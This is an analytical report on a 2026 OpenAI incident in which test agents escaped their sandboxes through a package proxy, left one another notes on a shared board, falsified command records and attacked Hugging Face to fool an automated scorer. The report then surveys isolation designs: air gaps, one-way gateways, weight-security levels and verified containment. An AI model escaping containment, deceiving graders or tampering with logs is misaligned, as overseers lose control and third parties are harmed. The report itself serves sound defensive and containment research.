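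The researchers also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it. From the published description of ExploitGym, the agents had inferred that this scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. The usual explanation, which OpenAI gave in its first statement, was that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but they had already worked out how to generate the flags within hours of finding one another. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how a flag was obtained, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it already had.

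Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The team found these agents unreliable and sometimes too charitable towards the agents they were describing. The team noticed no deliberate deception by its AI readers, but doubted that it would have caught any.

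The records were incomplete. The researchers estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some commands, although every case the researchers found was a small, obvious trial. OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, but it provided free use of its models and could remove non-public information before publication.

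The agreed scope is the most important limitation for anyone interested in isolation. The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its plans for repair. The evidence of how the agents behaved after they found the message board is therefore independent, but the history of the proxy and the cost of replacing it come from OpenAI.

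### The way out through the update channel

An incident on 9 July gives unusually direct evidence that the update channel was the weak point. An agent took control of the virtual machine surrounding its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package proxy, which was a permitted route.

OpenAI's engineers had thought carefully about the sandboxes themselves. In a talk on 1 July, described by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained why the company favoured small virtual machines, each with its own copy of the operating system's core. An agent that took over such a machine would still not control the computer running it. Bhardwaj warned that models might try to break out in an "overzealous" effort to help. However, a stronger sandbox offers little protection if agents inside it can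 take over an outside service that has internet access. In the 2016 breach of South Korea's military network, too, intruders took over a server that supplied updates.

The proxy also undermined the isolation between agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they all installed software from the same store and could see traces of what others had fetched. Wijk and colleagues understood that the product was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. A shared proxy like this could have carried the notes between agents even with no internet connection.

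Agents also tried to use the proxy to attack other machines. They replaced a trusted software image in the proxy's store with their own, which OpenAI's test machines might later have loaded and run. OpenAI found no evidence that any of them did. If one had, the channel that supplied the AI with updates would have delivered a malicious update written by that AI.

Faster patching would not have closed the main way out, because the agents used zero-days, flaws that had no patch yet. OpenAI quickly fixed one flaw in early July, and the agents found another. Outdated software did contribute on 19 July, when agents noticed that the machine running the proxy had a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They obtained the public exploit code and adapted it to take control of the machine.

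Removing the proxy would not have closed every route either. In May, agents in some runs could read web pages through the cache. They used that access and exposed logins to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's website. More generally, an agent may turn any service it can use into a route out if that service can reach the internet.

### How far missing resources explain the workaround

The May notes are a clear case of a workaround channel, because the agents' tasks required files that the boundary blocked. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

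The July escape is harder to explain by a lack of outside packages or information. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. If a task is impossible in that way, no package or web page could have supplied a legitimate solution, and the agents needed either a solvable task or permission to give up.

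Task difficulty and time may each have played a part, but they are hard to separate in this comparison because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to explore. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board.

A case from 13 May also suggests that internet access alone would not have prevented the misconduct, and that it can give an agent more ways to break the rules. An agent looking for the same protein file could read the web during its run. After searching public sources without success, it used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to continue looking.

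Unmet needs explain only some of the agents' behaviour, as with the unapproved messaging at the Pentagon. But the agents' workaround spread quickly, with 76 agents posting on the main board within six hours of the first note there in July. Some agents declined to join in and called the activity unethical, but others could still use whatever the participants had discovered.

Operators can therefore reduce the pressure on agents to escape, without weakening the isolation, by checking that each task is possible with the tools provided and letting an agent stop when it is not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should help when a task is broken by mistake, but a test of attacking skill will always include tasks that some agents cannot solve.

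### Training, safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI also blames its training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, and some of those attempts succeeded by cheating. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing for flaws became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

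The leaks in May and June may have made matters worse. According to OpenAI, the research model's training overlapped with the period when agents had an unofficial message board and internet access through the proxy. If using either helped an agent finish its tasks, training would have reinforced the habit. Erasing the notes on 6 July would not have removed any such habit. A leak during training can therefore do lasting harm even if it causes no damage at the time, because the model may learn to look for other leaks.

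The test also ran without protections that customers' versions have. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT, and found that models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This reduction requires no change to the network, although the figure comes from OpenAI's own test.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents are running. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does is

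**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If, for illustration, each agent's chance of escaping, *p*, is 0.1% and a company runs 10,000 agents, at least one escape is almost certain. Cutting *p* to 0.001% lowers the chance of at least one escape to about 10%. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. A shared message board makes the first escape matter more, since every other agent can copy it.

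OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the activity earlier.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Investigated, but let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigating the proxy's failure found an unauthorised account and signs of a takeover | Rebuilt the proxy and resumed testing on 7 July |
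| 19 July | A tool detected unusual use of the proxy's credentials | Stopped the tests and began a wider investigation |

The staff who investigated on 27 June recognised that agents were using the proxy as a message board. The leaders handling the failure a week later did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI therefore treated a containment failure as a server fault, repaired the server and restarted the agents.

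OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company improved the system's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. But no such monitoring ran on these tests, and even a mediocre monitor might have detected agents openly discussing an attack on another company.

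Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for judging the model's intent once, at the start. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports Alabi's view that each time an agent gains a new ability during a long task, there should be a new decision about which tools it can use and whether it can continue. By that standard, the first unauthorised connection in May should have led OpenAI to review every run that used the proxy.

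The proxy still mattered, because a closed one would have removed the route the agents took. Better training would have made an escape less likely, and better monitoring would have shortened it. OpenAI was unlucky to need all of these protections at once, but it had deliberately weakened some of them for the test and had evidence since May that another was failing.

### What tighter isolation cost

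On 20 July OpenAI first cut off all outgoing network access from the environment, then removed the package proxy. It also required every sandbox there to run inside a virtual machine. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

The company then rebuilt its defences on the assumption that an agent might take over any single machine or service. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but it can use a cached copy of web content when a task needs it. Separate controls at the sandbox and across the wider network enforce this, so one failure should not open a path out. OpenAI has isolated, restricted or replaced the remaining shared services, and is using its own models to look for gaps.

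OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the price:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.
- Many other research jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.
- Monitoring uses additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

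Safety research also had to move, though OpenAI gave it priority. This is an awkward side effect of isolation, because researchers need access to advanced models to learn how to make them safer.

OpenAI described the effect as "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing needed to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate is for investigating a failure and does not include the delays.

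The delay was also partly due to Astra, a forthcoming model. In early August OpenAI found signs that Astra might have hacking abilities that the company's safety policy classes as critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay the tighter isolation caused.

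Jobs can run again once engineers have moved them to a secure environment, but the restrictions will probably have lasting drawbacks too. Monitoring continues to use computing power, and a researcher who needs an unusual tool may have to wait for approval. In October OpenAI went further and described moving the training and testing of its most advanced models offline. After the July incident, it evidently considered live access less valuable, or more dangerous, than it had in the spring.

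### Calls for true air gaps

Security specialists quickly argued that restricted network access was no longer enough. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity business, said developers "need true air gap so that these agents can't jump" (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Andrew Scott of Todyl, a security supplier, said developers should definitely consider an air gap. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology recommended his own company's testing centre as a safe place to try such models.

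All three work for companies that sell security or testing services, so they have a commercial interest in stricter isolation. So does Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, who told The Stack that the agents had not needed a live package proxy. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes a growing market of start-ups that specialise in securing AI sandboxes.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group with no obvious product to sell, also called for air-gapped networks and predicted that companies would not pay for them "until they're forced to", according to ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's changes since July partly contradict her prediction, because no regulator had ordered them, but the company made them only after a public failure had put pressure on it.

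An air gap would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face. The agents needed an internet connection for their attack, and they could not have gained one by exploiting a package proxy that was itself offline. An air gap would also have been easy to use for ExploitGym, since the tests lasted only days and OpenAI could have loaded the packages beforehand.

With the gap in place, agents inside it could still have written to one another through a shared service, tampered with their records and attacked OpenAI's machines on the same network.

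Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks developers who rely only on securing test environments are fighting a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will keep searching for holes. She wants common standards for training models that have no urge to cheat.

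Her argument applies most strongly to software boundaries. A more capable agent can find flaws that earlier agents missed, and in July agents found a new flaw less than two days after OpenAI fixed the previous one. The argument applies less directly to a physical gap, where there is no connection to hack. But a more capable agent might persuade someone to carry something across the gap, or exploit a connection that people had left in place by mistake.

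The problem was not limited to OpenAI's proxy, although OpenAI's case was the largest of those described here. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also seen models escape from sandboxes, and that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security tests.

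Air gaps and better training also protect against different failures. Developers need a boundary because they cannot yet confirm that a model has lost its motive to cheat, and they need models that do not search for gaps because any boundary may be incomplete. A developer with limited time has to choose which to improve first. For a short test of attacking skills, the air gap is the better first step because engineers already know how to build one.

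### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November the debate had moved from isolating tests to isolating the models themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people proposed reserving future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

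Internal use reduces some risks because fewer people can misuse the model, the weights stay in fewer places, and the company can withdraw it easily. OpenAI shut down its research model within days of discovering the attack, which didn't affect customers because none used it. Withdrawing a model would be harder if the company depended on it for its own research, just as the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude.

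An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July incident supports this, since the model behind most of the attack was already internal and used by only a small number of OpenAI's staff. It also had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sold to the public, because the company had designed many of its protections for customers. A policy of keeping models internal would not have changed the attack on Hugging Face unless it also required those protections, or a stronger boundary, inside the company.

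Keeping the best models internal would also leave everyone else with older ones. Banks and software makers would have to defend themselves with these older models, while the companies holding newer ones decided what help to offer. Outsiders would have less chance to discover a model's faults, too. In July, Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and cut the agents off a week before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own.

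## Designs that let updates into a closed system

OpenAI removed its package proxy after the July escape, but an isolated system still needs new software. Engineers have several ways to bring it in without a live connection. Most of them reduce at least one of the three drawbacks of isolation (staleness, slower fixes and workaround channels), but all of them leave some risk in the files they let through. The evidence comes mainly from standards and design documents, which record what experts recommend, and hardly anyone has measured how often these designs stop an attack.

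### One-way gateways

A typical one-way gateway sends data down an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can come back, whatever software runs on either side. Most network programs rely on replies to confirm that messages have arrived, so software on each side has to imitate the missing replies. The sender can't tell whether a file arrived intact.

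American nuclear plants use these gateways to send data out. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance allows data to flow from the most protected systems, such as reactor safety controls, to less protected ones, but not the other way. Engineers in an office can read the plant's temperatures and pressures but can't send it commands. This removes one reason to create a workaround channel. It doesn't help keep the protected systems current, because updates can't come in through the gateway and someone has to carry them in.

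A site that wants updates can install a one-way gateway that lets data in but not out. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues reproduces a text in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists ways to control what passes between networks, including one-way hardware and trustworthy ways to change the security labels on information. A site needs both, because somebody still has to decide whether to raise the integrity level (Biba's term) of an incoming file.

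Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends converting an incoming file to a simpler format, sending it across a one-way link, and checking on the other side that it has the expected structure. Conversion destroys most malicious code hidden in a document, so it suits the reports and spreadsheets that keep a model's knowledge current. It can't clean a software patch, because a patch is itself code and has to arrive unchanged. It also preserves a document's text, including anything written to mislead the model.

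Gateways can also protect records. Nevo and colleagues suggest using one to send monitoring logs to a separate air-gapped network, where an intruder on the main network can't edit them. This wouldn't correct entries that an agent had falsified before they were sent.

The claim that data can't flow backwards through these gateways rests on simple physics and needs little testing. It is harder to tell whether the gateways reduce breaches, because the sites that install them also tend to have guards, vetted staff and large security budgets.

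### Fixed copies of software libraries

A fixed copy of selected packages can replace a live package proxy. People choose the packages in advance, and the isolated machines can install only those. An agent then has no internet-connected server to attack through its requests. If the copy is also read-only, agents can't leave one another notes in it, as OpenAI's agents did on the proxy.

Nevo and colleagues describe a strict version called a gold image, a read-only master copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights. Staff compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and frequently compare the software in use with the master. A mismatch may come from a break-in or an honest mistake, and staff need to correct it either way.

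A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it, so a file that was malicious when it was approved will still match. Nevo and colleagues therefore also ask, at their higher levels, for records of how each program was built. They point out that these records don't rule out malicious source code and don't cover the other packages a program depends on. A team has to check those separately.

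That is a lot of work, especially for AI developers. Nevo and colleagues write that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. A company would have to either spend heavily on securing these platforms or build its own.

Keeping a fixed copy of a wide range of packages inside the system can reduce workarounds, because a researcher who finds the right package there has no reason to look elsewhere. But it tends to leave the system more out of date, because the packages don't change until someone updates them.

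### Inspection and joint approval

Thiergart and colleagues propose a staging area for external data, where automated screening applies stricter thresholds to riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the data centre. Human reviewers may check everything the screening flags or a sample large enough to tell whether it works. Software that will run close to the weights must also pass testing and be cryptographically signed. The most sensitive operations require two people, at least one from a specially vetted group.

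Nevo and colleagues likewise want at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to force it through. At a higher level they add a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it.

All this makes fixes slower, but it lets an owner who would otherwise refuse all imports accept some, and a researcher who knows how to get an import approved has less reason to bring it in another way. Neither document reports how many malicious files such reviews catch. Two reviewers who rely on the same scan offer less protection than two who check independently. Reviewers also can't tell what a new model will do by reading its weights.

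### One monthly bundle, step by step

Suppose an isolated site imports a bundle of software every 30 days and accepts only versions that have been public for at least a week. The times below are made up, but the steps come from the designs above.

| Step | Days | What might stop a malicious file | How it could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the minimum age and the next bundle | 7 to 37 | Outsiders discover it and the publisher withdraws it | Nobody outside notices |
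| Screening in the staging area | 2 | A scanner recognises it, or its signature is wrong | It is new and has a genuine signature |
| Trial on a spare copy of the system | 3 | It crashes the system or tries to contact an outside server | It stays inactive until later |
| Approval by two people after a 24-hour hold | 1 | A reviewer asks why the package is there | The harmful part looks like ordinary code |
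| Transfer through the gateway | 1 | Its hash differs from that of the approved file | It was already malicious when staff approved it |
| Installation on a few machines, then the rest | 1 | Staff see the damage and stop | The damage comes later |

A patch takes between 15 and 45 days to arrive, with an average of 30. Of those 30 days, 22 are spent waiting and eight on checks and installation. A site that wants faster fixes should therefore change the schedule before it cuts the checks. Bundling patches weekly would cut the average to 18.5 days with every check still in place.

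Some patches are too urgent for the monthly bundle. Nevo and colleagues give seven days as an example of a deadline for installing critical security updates on production systems, starting at the third of their five levels. The levels are cumulative, so the deadline also applies to a completely isolated network at the top level. Even the bundled patch with the shortest wait would miss it. The site therefore needs a faster route for urgent patches that skips the minimum age and the wait for the next bundle. If screening, testing, the approval hold, and transfer with installation each took a day, such a patch could be installed in four days. The cost model of Beattie and colleagues could help the site decide which patches to send this way.

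Having several checks can give a false impression of safety if they miss the same files. When screening, testing and review each miss half of all malicious files, one in eight gets past all three if their mistakes are unrelated, but half get through if all three miss the same well-made files. The poisoned SolarWinds update, which carried a genuine signature, was the kind of well-made file that all three would miss.

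### Short-lived environments

Operators can also discard an environment after each use and build a new one from a master copy. Anything an intruder or an agent left behind disappears with the old environment, and the new one can contain the latest software. Because staff don't have to repair each running machine, this can reduce both the time software stays out of date and the time a fix takes, if someone keeps the master copy up to date.

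*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers. Each time the sandbox starts, it creates a new microVM, a small virtual machine. The agent's login details stay outside the virtual machine, and a separate program adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. A user can block the agent's internet access except to the service that runs its model.

Two features of the design limit the benefit of starting with a new microVM. SideKernel builds its microVMs from a Linux kernel and base system that Prasakis pinned by hash, so a new one is clean but no more current than the last until somebody changes those files. Users can also save their installed packages for later sessions. Prasakis added this option because people disliked setting everything up again, but it can also preserve a malicious package.

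Rebuilding also leaves unrepaired flaws in place, as OpenAI learned when agents escaped through its rebuilt proxy. Prasakis compared SideKernel with other sandboxes on 23 tests of convenience, such as copying files and saving settings, but these tests don't measure how well SideKernel resists attack.

### The isolating software must stay current too

A sandbox is itself a program with flaws that need patches. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined five products for running AI-written code and the engine in each that separates the code from the host machine. They found 11 published flaws in the engines over the 24 months to 20 May 2026. Seven were of a kind that lets code escape to the host or might help it do so. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system underneath, had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period, though most of the engines at least partly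 shield it from the sandboxed code.

The engines' makers published the warning and the patch on the same day for eight of the flaws. For the other three, all in Google's gVisor, the fix had been available for more than a year before the flaw became public. Andronchik and Lokhmakov caution that a same-day patch doesn't prove fast work, because makers who learn of a flaw privately usually hold back the warning until the patch is ready.

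The delay came from the products built on these engines. One of them, arrakis, had used the same engine version for at least 471 days and missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The default version for customers who run E2B on their own machines hadn't changed for 399 days, and it lacked a patch, available for at least 44 days, for a possible escape. Nobody outside the company could tell which version E2B's hosted service used. The other three products were up to date.

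Both outdated products use microVMs, generally a stronger form of isolation than the shared-kernel containers in Daytona, which was up to date. A buyer who compared only the type of isolation would not have noticed that the microVM products were outdated. Both also show that a fixed copy can fall out of date. Fixing an engine's version protects users from a bad update, but somebody has to decide when to move to the next version, and arrakis's developers had no policy for that. An expiry date on each fixed version would at least force developers to decide.

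Five products and 11 flaws are too few to rank the engines by safety. One engine, libkrun, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not count that in its favour because probably nobody had searched it thoroughly.

### Most coding agents in one survey ran without a sandbox

Even a good design only helps if people use it. Before building his sandbox, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, only 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

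He recruited respondents from his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech, and treats the results as an informal signal. A third of the sample worked in security, so use among ordinary programmers could well be lower. Some coding agents also come with their own sandbox, and respondents may have differed on whether to count it.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble getting networking to work, eight had to set up their tools from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Inconveniences like these lead people to create workaround channels or give up on isolation. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

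Among those who had never used a sandbox, 60% said they hadn't considered it, and about 26% said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort. The second group might use a sandbox if it were easier, but the first group won't unless the makers of coding agents turn it on by default.

### What formally verified containment proves

Testing a boundary shows only that it held against the attacks tried. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead applied mathematical proof to an agent framework, the ordinary program that carries out a model's decisions. The model chooses actions from a fixed list, and the framework either performs or blocks each one.

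The proof makes no assumptions about the model's goals or ability. It treats the model as a source that might choose any action on the list, with any details, in any order. If *s* is the state of the framework, *a* the action the model chooses, *e* the resulting effect on the outside world and Π the safety policy, then

**Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*, for every sequence of actions**

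Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the framework always obeys the policy. They then prove that every step of a detailed model matches a permitted step of the simplified one, so the detailed model obeys the policy too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both proofs and translates the result into an executable program.

The method was applied to PocketFlow, a very small framework, with a list of only four kinds of action. The verified version reads files only in its assigned folder, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps.

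The proof doesn't depend on which model is inside, so an operator could keep the system current by installing a new and more capable model without proving the boundary again. A change to the framework does need a new proof, but checking takes only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

The proof doesn't cover the software that runs the framework, the operating system, the sandbox, the hardware, or timing leaks. Moon and Varshney also have to assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework, and that Dafny works correctly. They recommend a conventional sandbox underneath. Under the rule that Singh and colleagues propose, a claim that the whole system contains the AI would be no stronger than the evidence for that sandbox.

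The policy can also be incomplete. Moon and Varshney had AI models write much of the formal specification. In some runs, a safety rule applied to a record that was always empty, so the rule always held but protected nothing. The specification still passed all three of their quality checks.

The list of actions is a harder limit, because a proof that an agent performs only listed actions guarantees very little if one of them is "run any command". Coding agents usually need a command line. In July, a proof that OpenAI's agents could contact only the package proxy would have remained true while the agents took over the proxy.

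### Five security levels for model weights

In the best-known plan for isolating advanced AI, Nevo and colleagues considered only how to stop people from stealing or copying a model's weights. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should withstand. The levels also include expectations about updates, which become stricter as the isolation increases.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | How it isolates the weights | Example deadline for security updates |
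|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and encryption | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Kept on servers, never on laptops | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies behind restricted interfaces | 2 days and 7 days for critical updates |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A physically separate system with hardware caps on outgoing data | As SL3 |
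| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights | As SL3 |

At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by any route. A 1-terabyte model would take 20 months to leak at that rate. Nevo and colleagues warn that a thief might store each of the model's weights in fewer bits and still have a good copy. If that shrank the file to a quarter of its size, the model could leak in five months, so the cap is not enough without the reviewers.

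One design restricts only what goes out, so a large monthly bundle can still come in. But the software in the bundle must come from the company's own staff or an extremely reliable source, which rules out most of what AI researchers normally install. Staff also may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to find the cause of a critical failure.

The isolated network is for training and research that needs direct access to the weights. A model that serves customers can't run on it, so Nevo and colleagues suggest special hardware, similar to the devices that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. The hardware would run the model and allow limited further training, but would have no way to output the weights. They knew of no such device in 2024.

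"Securing AI Model Weights" predicts that the upper security levels would considerably reduce productivity, convenience and collaboration, but doesn't estimate by how much. The more than 30 experts interviewed for the report disagreed most about these levels. Some said a company could limit outgoing data without hindering legitimate work, while others said the limits would severely harm that work and wouldn't stop theft either. A few thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures might take five years to put in place.

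### What later work has added

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Their draft standard therefore covers what takes longest to arrange, such as secure buildings and new AI chip features, which chip makers have to design years ahead.

It also shows more concretely how isolation would hinder research. Each enclave that holds weights must fit in a single building, and any transfer too large for its capped connection has to travel on encrypted disks. Companies often want to spread a training run over several sites, which must then exchange results constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may become infeasible under their rules. They mention a speculative alternative in which each site trains separately and the sites exchange results by disk once a day.

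To keep research moving, the design sets different rules for the enclaves and the surrounding air-gapped network. Inside an enclave, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may write and try out code interactively. In the surrounding network, AI models can run experiments they have written themselves, in confined machines, without full human review. This is a sensible compromise for protecting the weights, but it does less to contain the model, because a misaligned model would have the most freedom where people check its code least. OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own research computers from a similar position in July.

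A measure that Nevo and colleagues proposed against theft could also help with containment. At SL4, a company places a test program beside the weights, and the program constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. If it succeeds, staff learn of a hole in the boundary before a thief or an AI does. However, the program can find only the kinds of hole its developers thought to look for.

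In July 2026 RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It identified 44 ways to steal them and proposed five further security levels. Isolation helps less here because the knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation.
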